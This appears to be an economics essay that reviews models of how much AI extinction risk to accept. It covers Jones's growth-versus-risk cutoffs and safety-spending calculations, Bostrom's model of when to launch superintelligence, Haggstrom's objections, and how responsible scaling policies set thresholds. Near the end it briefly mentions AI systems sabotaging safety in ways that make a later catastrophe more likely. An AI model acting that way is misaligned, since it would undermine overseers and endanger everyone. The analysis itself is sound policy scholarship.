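Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10 per cent for each year it runs, about five times the usual American rate. Each year also carries a 1 per cent risk that the AI kills everyone, a figure Jones admits is made up. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same higher amount for ever.

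1. After T years of AI, consumption is c = c₀e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). With N people, expected wellbeing is e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ.
2. Running AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of h. It raises wellbeing at a proportional rate of g × c × u′(c)/u(c).
3. The planner should stop when these rates are equal, which gives u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h.

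N and ρ multiply all of expected wellbeing, so neither affects the best T. Someone who cares a lot about the year 3000 should stop at the same point as someone who hardly cares about it, because extinction and extra growth each change wellbeing in every future year by the same proportion.

The left side of the stopping rule is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for extra money. The planner should switch AI off when the ratio reaches g/h, which is 10.

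How soon that happens depends on η. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and this reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. If η is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer.

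| η | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns AI on. With 10 per cent growth, the planner uses AI only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 per cent, whichever of these values η takes. With logarithmic utility, a small difference in the estimated risk can change the planner's choice from forty years of use to none, and no one can estimate the risk from AI nearly that precisely.

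Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk from AI. With η at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. If AI carried a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse it, but she would gain by running it for more than five years and accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

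The discount rate cancels out only because nobody in this model gets richer without AI. Suppose instead that consumption keeps growing at 2 per cent a year after the planner switches AI off. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, she should run AI for 30 years if ρ is 2 per cent, for 20 years if it is 1 per cent, and not at all if it is 0.5 per cent. With η at 2, she should run it only if ρ is above 3.5 per cent. Ordinary growth will make later lives better even without AI, so extinction would destroy more, and a more patient planner gives that loss more weight.

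### A single gamble

Jones's other model includes ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year for ever. Deploying AI either raises that rate to 10 per cent or, in an extreme case he calls a singularity, makes consumption infinite at once. The risk of extinction comes only once, at deployment. The risk cutoff is the highest such risk at which the planner should still deploy AI.

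Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date. The population grows at the birth rate, b, minus the death rate, m, so the future loses weight at an effective rate of R = ρ − b + m. If births balance deaths, R is just ρ. For a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged, the cutoff is

1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g₀/R)

where v is the value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. With v at 6, η at 2 and g₀ at 2 per cent, the first fraction is 1/7. At an effective rate of 2 per cent, the second is 1/2, so the cutoff is 7.1 per cent. At 0.55 per cent the second fraction falls to 0.22 and the cutoff to 3.1 per cent. As R approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

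With η at 2, even infinite consumption raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would bring it to 6.5 in about 35 years and to 6.9 in about 115. AI's advantage therefore fades over a century or so, while extinction would deprive people of nearly 7 units in every later year. A patient planner gives more weight to those later years.

The curvature of utility matters even more than patience does in these examples. Jones's cutoffs at an effective rate of 2 per cent, with no change in mortality, are:

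| η | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

For a singularity, raising η from 1.01 to 2 lowers the highest acceptable risk by more than 90 per cent, while cutting the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 per cent lowers it by a little over half. If η is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit. Whatever her discount rate, the planner should then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

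Nobody has observed what people gain from consuming fifty times as much as today's Americans, so the choice of η is partly a guess. New kinds of goods might keep extra consumption valuable, as Chow and colleagues noted when discussing interest rates. In that case, the upper limit of 7 and the cutoffs would be too low.

### Longer lives and larger populations

An AI that could bring 10 per cent growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers one that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With η at 2, the cutoff for acceptable risk then rises from 7.1 to 30 per cent if consumption is infinite, and from 4.9 to 29 per cent if growth is 10 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra money does, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

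Less discounting now has the opposite effect. When Jones lowers the effective rate without AI from 2 to 0.55 per cent, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent. The reason lies in R. Halving the death rate lowers R by half a percentage point, from 2 to 1.5 per cent in one case and from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent in the other. With infinite consumption and η at 2, the future with AI is worth 7/R:

| Effective rate without AI | Value without AI | Value with AI and half the deaths | Risk cutoff |
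|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 325 | 467 | 30% |
| 0.55% | 1,234 | 14,000 | 91% |

Lower mortality reduces R because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. If births balanced deaths before, the population now grows by 0.5 per cent a year for ever. At that rate, eight billion people become about 1.2 trillion in a thousand years, and three-fifths of the 14,000 comes from wellbeing after that date. The planner therefore accepts a 91 per cent risk of extinction mainly for the sake of a population too large for any planet to hold.

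Jones recognises the concern about population growth and offers an example without such growth. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for L years with constant wellbeing u, and nobody discounts. Total wellbeing at any time is N × L × u. If AI doubles L, total wellbeing doubles, so a utilitarian should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

This removes permanent growth, but there are still twice as many people alive at any time. If births per year halve when lifespans double, N × L stays the same. A utilitarian who adds up years of wellbeing then sees no gain from the longer lives, and the cutoff in this example falls from 50 per cent to zero.

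The same assumption determines the direction of discounting's effect in the larger model. The table below applies Jones's formulas to three ways of counting people, with η = 2, infinite consumption and half the death rate. In the two rows that count everyone, births equal deaths before AI.

| Whose wellbeing counts | ρ = 2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.55% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 24% | 30% | 36% | 48% |
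| Everyone, if the population grows for ever | 30% | 52% | 91% | any risk below 100% |
| Everyone, if births fall to keep the population constant | 7.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Most of the extra years that people alive now would gain from longer lives lie decades ahead. Less discounting therefore makes them more willing to gamble, although even with ρ at zero the cutoff is only 52 per cent. For someone who counts everyone and expects a constant population, less discounting makes the gamble worse. So a developer who argues that people who care about the future should accept more risk because AI will cure diseases must either assume a larger future population or leave future people out of the evaluation.

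The last row may be too strict. In that row, a death followed by a birth counts as no loss, since the number of years lived is unchanged. Many people think it is better for one person to live 200 years than for two people to live 100 each, perhaps because death is bad in itself or because long lives allow projects that short ones don't. Anyone who agrees should accept somewhat more risk than the last row shows. But they should not use the middle row's figures, because those depend on the number of people, not on how long each one lives.

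Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to a tenth of the population dying for certain, and he notes that many people would disagree. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. In his model the two are also equally bad for later generations, because with a fixed birth rate a smaller population stays smaller for ever. A real population could recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from extinction, which is a reason to set lower cutoffs for extinction risk if future people count.

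All these cutoffs apply to a choice between deploying AI now and never deploying it. If safety work during a delay could lower the risk, later generations could have the longer lives without taking the original risk. Jones leaves out both delay and safety spending, so choosing a launch date requires a different model.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much making it safer is worth. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual output per person of $85,000.

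How much of this it makes sense to spend depends on whether the spending works. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. For an American aged about 40, the value of remaining life is about 180 years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

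In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, safety work can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's output would remove half of that removable part. Jones counts only people alive now. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best share of output to spend ranges from 5.9 per cent, if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if he also counts one future population the size of today's.

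He then draws the uncertain figures at random ten million times:

| Assumptions | Average share of output | Simulations in which spending nothing is best | Simulations that support at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| One future population as well, same risk | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Only people alive now, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

The results vary widely around the average. In a third of the simulations in the first row, the best policy is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Researchers have no good measurements of how much a billion dollars of safety work lowers the risk of extinction, so the spread in Jones's results comes from ranges he chose.

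The discount rate has a modest effect in the main case because Jones takes the $10 million directly from agencies' figures, which already reflect any impatience people have about their own lives. Jones discounts by about 1 per cent a year over the ten years before the risk arrives, which gives a best share of 15.8 per cent. The share would be about 16.9 per cent with no discounting and about 11.4 per cent with a rate of 5 per cent.

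Discounting matters much more once future people count in full. Jones's "modest altruism" adds only one future population. Someone with no pure time preference, who expects a constant population and an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, should add roughly twelve, and under Jones's equation she would then spend about half of output on safety. But a case for spending several times today's amounts doesn't depend on counting future people. An official who cares only about current citizens can accept it if she thinks the risk is near 1 per cent and that safety work has a fair chance of reducing it.

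### Harm that can't be undone

Most harm from AI would leave people alive to deal with it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that speeds up output growth but may have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. As time passes without a disaster, a planner grows more confident that none is coming, so she should let more industries adopt the technology.

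In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start. Half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, but almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for more caution here because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and because the distant benefits become so large that a few years' delay matters relatively little. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

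In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the discount rate strongly affects how widely the technology is used. With growth at 2.6 per cent and their standard discount rate of 4 per cent, about 78 per cent of industries would use it after 40 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, only 18 per cent would, and at 5 per cent all of them would. They call this rate ρ, but they assume that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people are. That sets η at zero, so ρ and r are equal in the Ramsey rule, and they choose 4 per cent to match an interest rate. Their result is therefore about discounting goods, not future lives.

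Whether to deploy also depends on how people learn about the danger. In the model, news of it arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if regulators learn mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible. This is a good reason to try AI tutors in some schools but little reason to run a system that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to apply what was learned.

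Companies will usually adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the industries where it could do most harm until the danger looks small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a model of two competing developers that shows how much ignoring the other's losses lowers the bar for deployment. A planner acting for both should deploy only if the payoff exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that it goes safely and D is each developer's loss if it doesn't. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and π at 0.95, the payoff must be at least about 116. A developer that counted only its own loss would deploy for about 63, even without a rival. The planner's threshold still leaves out losses to anyone other than the two developers.

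### When stopping is dangerous too

Jones's planner faces no extinction risk if she rejects AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that zero risk is the wrong baseline once dangerous technologies exist. Growth can then lower total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people willing to spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

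Suppose humanity must get through a dangerous 50-year stage, with an extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year, before it reaches safety. Its chance of dying out during that stage is 39 per cent. If AI halved the length of the stage, the chance would fall to 22 per cent. A planner who wanted only to maximise the chance of survival should therefore accept a one-off extinction risk from AI of up to 22 per cent, whatever her values of ρ and η. If the background hazard were 0.1 per cent a year, she should accept at most 2.5 per cent. The argument for speed is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks AI is the main danger.

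Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also allows for exceptions. In an earlier version of their paper (2024), they say that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Competing developers skipping safety tests would be an example of both.

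## When to deploy: how discounting changes the best delay

Jones's models leave out the option of delaying deployment for safety work. Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on whose wellbeing counts and what AI would do for them.

### When everyone who might live counts

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, provided that everyone who might ever live counts. Suppose humanity has a billion years left to enjoy advanced technology, and launching that technology today carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The expected loss is ten million years. If nothing else threatened humanity, an impersonal evaluator who doesn't discount would therefore wait up to ten million years to remove the risk, even if the years spent waiting were worth nothing to her.

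Pure time preference removes nearly all of this patience. With ρ at 1 per cent, postponing the whole future by a year makes it worth 1 per cent less, so she would wait only about one year to remove the same risk. At 0.1 per cent, she would wait about ten years.

Binder's 2021 model weighs the progress of safety research against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard h, the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Suppose launching now would cause extinction with probability P, and research lowers P at a continuous rate k. Waiting a year then raises the chance of a safe launch by about kP/(1 − P) of its current level, but lowers the chance of reaching the launch by h. The two are equal when P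 = h/(k + h).

With k at 10 per cent and h at 0.1 per cent, the planner should launch once the risk falls to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, she waits 39 years. A planner with a ρ of 1.5 per cent loses value at the rate h + ρ while she waits, so she would launch after 13 years, at a risk of 14 per cent. Both calculations assume that the future after a safe launch is so much better than the present that the years of waiting add almost nothing to the total value.

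### Bostrom's model of people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the effects on people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 per cent. This cutoff is far above Jones's because Jones assumed that AI would only double life expectancy.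 If AI added just 20 years to the 40, Bostrom's cutoff would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait. One in forty of them dies each year during the delay, while research lowers the risk from launching by a fixed proportion each year. With no discounting, and with life after launch longer but no better, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
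|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If research makes fast progress, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it makes almost none, waiting mainly means more people die before launch. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly.

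The risk can still be high after the best delay. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance that everyone dies is still 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower that chance by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of the population would die of ordinary causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch.

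### How pure time preference changes the date

Most of a 1,400-year life lies centuries ahead, so discounting greatly reduces its value. At a discount rate (ρ) of 3 per cent, an ordinary remaining life is worth 18 years of present wellbeing and the longer one is worth only 33. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the risk below which launching is better falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

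Bostrom finds that discounting the future pushes the best launch date back if AI will only lengthen people's lives, even though it may seem obvious that impatient people should want the benefits sooner. If AI will also make their lives sufficiently better, discounting brings the best launch date forward. He doesn't say how much better life would have to be, but one can work it out from his model.

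Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. P is the current risk from launching, and it falls at the rate k. A year of life now has a value of 1, and a year of life after launch has a value of q.

1. For someone alive at a successful launch, the rest of life is worth C = q/(m₁ + ρ). Launching now is therefore worth (1 − P)C.
2. Each year of waiting brings a year of present life, worth 1, and lowers the risk, which is worth kPC.
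3. Waiting also costs (m₀ + ρ)(1 − P)C a year, because a person may die before the launch and because everything after it comes later.
4. People should launch when the gain from waiting has fallen to equal the cost, so that 1 + kPC = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − P)C.

Solving for P gives the risk at which they should launch:

P* = [(m₀ + ρ) − (m₁ + ρ)/q] / (k + m₀ + ρ)

Bostrom's appendix contains an equivalent formula. If the initial risk is P₀, the best delay is ln(P₀/P*)/k, or zero if P₀ is already below P*. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400, k at 0.1 and an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these delays:

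| What AI does for people alive now | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens life only (q = 1) | 9.5 years | 10.6 years | 11.6 years |
| Lengthens life and makes it twice as good (q = 2) | 9.3 years | 7.8 years | 6.7 years |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, Bostrom's tables give best delays of 11.3 and 6.7 years. His figure in the first row is slightly lower because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10 per cent each year, which makes k 0.105.

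If AI only lengthens life, launching it risks people's next few decades for extra years that mostly come later. Discounting reduces the value of those extra years more than that of the next few decades, so people should require better odds before launching. If AI also improves life, part of the benefit starts at launch, which gives impatient people more reason not to delay.

Differentiating P* with respect to ρ shows that discounting hastens the launch if k(q − 1) is greater than m₀ − m₁, and delays it if k(q − 1) is smaller. The effect therefore changes direction at

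q = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k

With the figures above, this is about 1.24. If AI made life exactly that much better, the best delay would be 9.4 years at any discount rate. The change in direction comes at a higher q when safety research is slower. At a k of 1 per cent, for example, it comes only when life is about 3.4 times as good.

Bostrom's tables show both effects for a life twice as good and an initial risk of 80 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, raising ρ from 1.5 to 5 per cent brings the launch forward from 12.2 to 10.1 years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the same change delays the launch from 21.9 to 31.4 years.

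People may also value extra years less when they already expect to live a long time. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he includes an estimate of this caution from health economics, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with life twice as good, ρ at 3 per cent, an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year.

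### A pause just before launch

Safety research may not make steady progress. Bostrom expects it to move fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for just under four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. With the same caution about long lives, life twice as good and ρ at 3 per cent, the best pauses are:

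| Initial risk | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

Each of these pauses ends when research is about to slow down. The first 1.3 years cut an initial risk of 50 per cent to 26 per cent. Five more years would lower it only to 20 per cent, and nearly 12 per cent of the people then alive would die in that time.

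If a capable system is still several years away, Bostrom's model often favours building it sooner so that the fast research can begin. Suppose developers would normally need five years to build it, during which the risk would start at 50 per cent and fall by 5 per cent a year. If they could build the system immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk were 95 per cent or more, they would have no reason to build it sooner.

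This strategy is dangerous if developers might hurry and then skip the pause. They would then launch with a risk of 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if they had taken the normal five years and launched without a pause.

Developers would also learn about the risk as they worked. Bostrom adds tests to the model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If research progresses by 10 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent during the five-year stage, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the average risk at launch rises slightly. Testing raises expected wellbeing in both cases, because developers can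 launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

### Keeping to a planned launch date

With a constant ρ, people in Bostrom's model keep to a planned delay unless they learn something new. The launch threshold P* depends on death rates, the pace of research, the quality of life and ρ, but not on the date. In the example with no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, people plan to launch after 9.5 years. Five years later, the risk has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent, and the same formula gives a further wait of 4.5 years.

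Births during the delay don't change the plan either, because the model assumes the same death rate at every age. In a real population, people of different ages would want different launch dates. By the same formula, someone with ten years left should want to launch almost at once, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait 13 years. In ten years, the people alive today will be older, but there will also be many young children. A government that always counts whoever is alive at the time may then want to wait longer than it had planned. Bostrom similarly points out that if the people in power are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

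Present bias can also upset a planned pause. Suppose a regulator gives wellbeing after the current year an extra weight of 0.6, like the β in Laibson's model, on top of a ρ of 3 per cent. A system is ready to launch with a risk of 15 per cent, and a year's pause would cut that by a quarter, to about 11 per cent. Life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Measured in years of present wellbeing, her two options are worth:

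| When she judges | Launch at once | Pause for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| On the day | 33.9 | 33.8 |

The first row leaves out the extra weight of 0.6 because it applies equally to both options when both are still in the future. She therefore plans to pause, but when the day comes she launches, because the better life would begin this year while the lower risk from pausing mostly protects later years. With eight billion people alive, skipping the pause adds about 300 million expected deaths from the launch and avoids nearly 200 million from other causes during the year, for a net increase of a little over 100 million.

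In this model, though, present bias changes the decision only when it is already close. The regulator abandons a planned pause if the risk on the day is between about 13 and 16 per cent. At higher risks she still pauses, because the long life after launch matters much more to her than a single year. Executives who expect large profits in the first year would be more tempted to abandon the pause.

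Present bias favours waiting rather than launching if (1 − P)q is less than 1, because launching then lowers expected wellbeing in the current year. This is always the case when AI only lengthens life, because launching then puts the current year at risk without improving it.

Bostrom worries more about endless postponement. People who have set a launch date for AI may think "not today" each time it arrives, which he compares to resolving to swim and then refusing to enter the cold water. Loss of future life isn't enough to explain this, because present bias reduces the weight of that loss too. For people to keep postponing, launching would need to have a large immediate downside, such as fear or the prospect of blame.

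Suppose an official loses 7 units in the year she launches and gains 10 in later years. With the same extra weight of 0.6 and no other discounting, launching today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1 to her, while launching next year is worth 0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8. She therefore puts it off, and next year she faces the same choice and puts it off again. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that the danger is greater if a single developer or international body controls the date.

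### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. Bostrom says that he examines only one perspective and that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a paper that policymakers may read as a case for speed.

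Under the launch formula, counting future people can greatly change the best delay. Suppose births replace deaths and everyone counts equally, so that the extinction hazard h replaces individual death rates, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Suppose also that h is 0.1 per cent before and after launch, life is twice as good afterwards, k is 0.1 and the initial risk is 50 per cent. The best delay is then 46 years if ρ is zero, 20 years if it is 1.5 per cent and 14 years if it is 3 per cent. If AI only lengthened lives, no risk would be worth taking for this impersonal evaluator. Discounting therefore hastens the launch for this evaluator whenever AI improves life, but may delay it for people alive now.

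Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom argues that the effects of people's concern for others might roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only concern for people who are already alive.

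Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. A supporter of an early launch could reply that people who die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. That is a reason to ask them what they want, but it doesn't entitle a developer to decide for them. The comparison with surgery supports Haggstrom, since surgeons need the patient's agreement even when an operation would raise her life expectancy, and one patient can't agree on behalf of another.

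The rate of safety progress is another weak point, because nobody has measured how fast research lowers the chance of extinction. In Bostrom's basic model with an initial risk of 50 per cent, people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, after 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent, and after 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent. So even if researchers found that progress was faster than they had thought, they might not know whether to lengthen or shorten the delay. Bostrom's versions with changing rates and safety tests are more realistic, but he had to assume the rates in those too.

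A badly run pause could also raise the risk. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers or to the military, and that computing power might keep growing during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about an international ban, which might become permanent. However, he thinks leading developers are only a few months ahead, so a pause that lasts only as long as their lead might be too short for even the 1.3 years of fast research in his scenario.

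Finally, medicine might extend people's lives without superintelligence. If the average remaining life were 80 years instead of 40, the best delay in the example with no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life would rise from 9.5 to 15.6 years. Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as developers have a capable system, even before they launch it. In the scenario where the system is ready now, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years with ρ at 3 per cent, and to 14.9 years with ρ at 1.5 per cent. Less discounting lengthens the pause here because launching now improves people's lives without extending them.

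Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall that quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough against ageing is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. But people could benefit from waiting even before they had the treatment. If they were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he suggests, it might make sense to postpone the launch for fifty years, since most of them could still expect to be alive then.

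## How governments and AI developers weigh benefits now against risk later

Bostrom's timing model needs a discount rate, an estimate of the danger and a decision about whose wellbeing counts. The British Treasury and the White House publish discount rates for ordinary public projects, but those rates apply to goods. The AI developer Anthropic has a detailed policy on catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but it doesn't specify a discount rate, a time horizon or how much to value people not yet born.

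The policy says that Anthropic aims to make its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. One danger it must consider is sabotage by an AI system that makes "a later global catastrophe" much more likely. The policy therefore gives some weight to later harm, but it doesn't specify how much. An executive with a ρ of zero and another with a ρ of 3 per cent could both follow it and reach opposite decisions.

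Legislators have mostly left developers to decide how to weigh benefits now against risk later. Anthropic (2026) says that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In such a framework, a developer can describe how it tests and guards its models without saying how it weighs near-term benefits, such as a cure in 2030, against the risk of losing humanity's long-term future.

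### What a risk threshold implies

AI developers set conditions instead of discount rates. They do this in responsible scaling policies, which the AI evaluation organisation METR helped to design. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), each policy specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

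Discounting treats a benefit as worth less the later it arrives, whereas a strict threshold sets a maximum acceptable risk. Under a threshold, no benefit is large enough to justify deployment while the risk is above the limit, but the rule gives no reason to wait for more safety work once the risk falls below it.

If the limit is a probability of extinction, the launch formula from Bostrom's model gives the ρ at which that limit would be best. The table assumes an evaluator who counts everyone equally and expects a constant population, a background extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and life to be twice as good after launch.

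| Launch when the risk falls to | Implied ρ if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Implied ρ if research cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 12.4% |

The yearly cuts are continuous rates. A very patient developer could therefore set a limit of 1 per cent, and so could a moderately impatient one that expects fast progress. That limit would be far too strict for someone who counts only people alive now, because with the slower research and no discounting she would launch at a risk of about 20 per cent.

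Anthropic's thresholds describe what models can do, so they can't be translated this way. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause. The policy recommends that a developer with such a model make "a strong argument" that it won't cause a catastrophe, but doesn't specify how low the probability of catastrophe must be.

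Limiting the risk from each model also does not limit the total risk. Ten models released one after another, each with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address this by covering all its public models together.

Competition makes the limit harder to interpret. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the basis of "marginal risk", arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger other developers already pose. If five developers each add one percentage point of risk, each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others. When this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report.

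### The case that counts mainly living people

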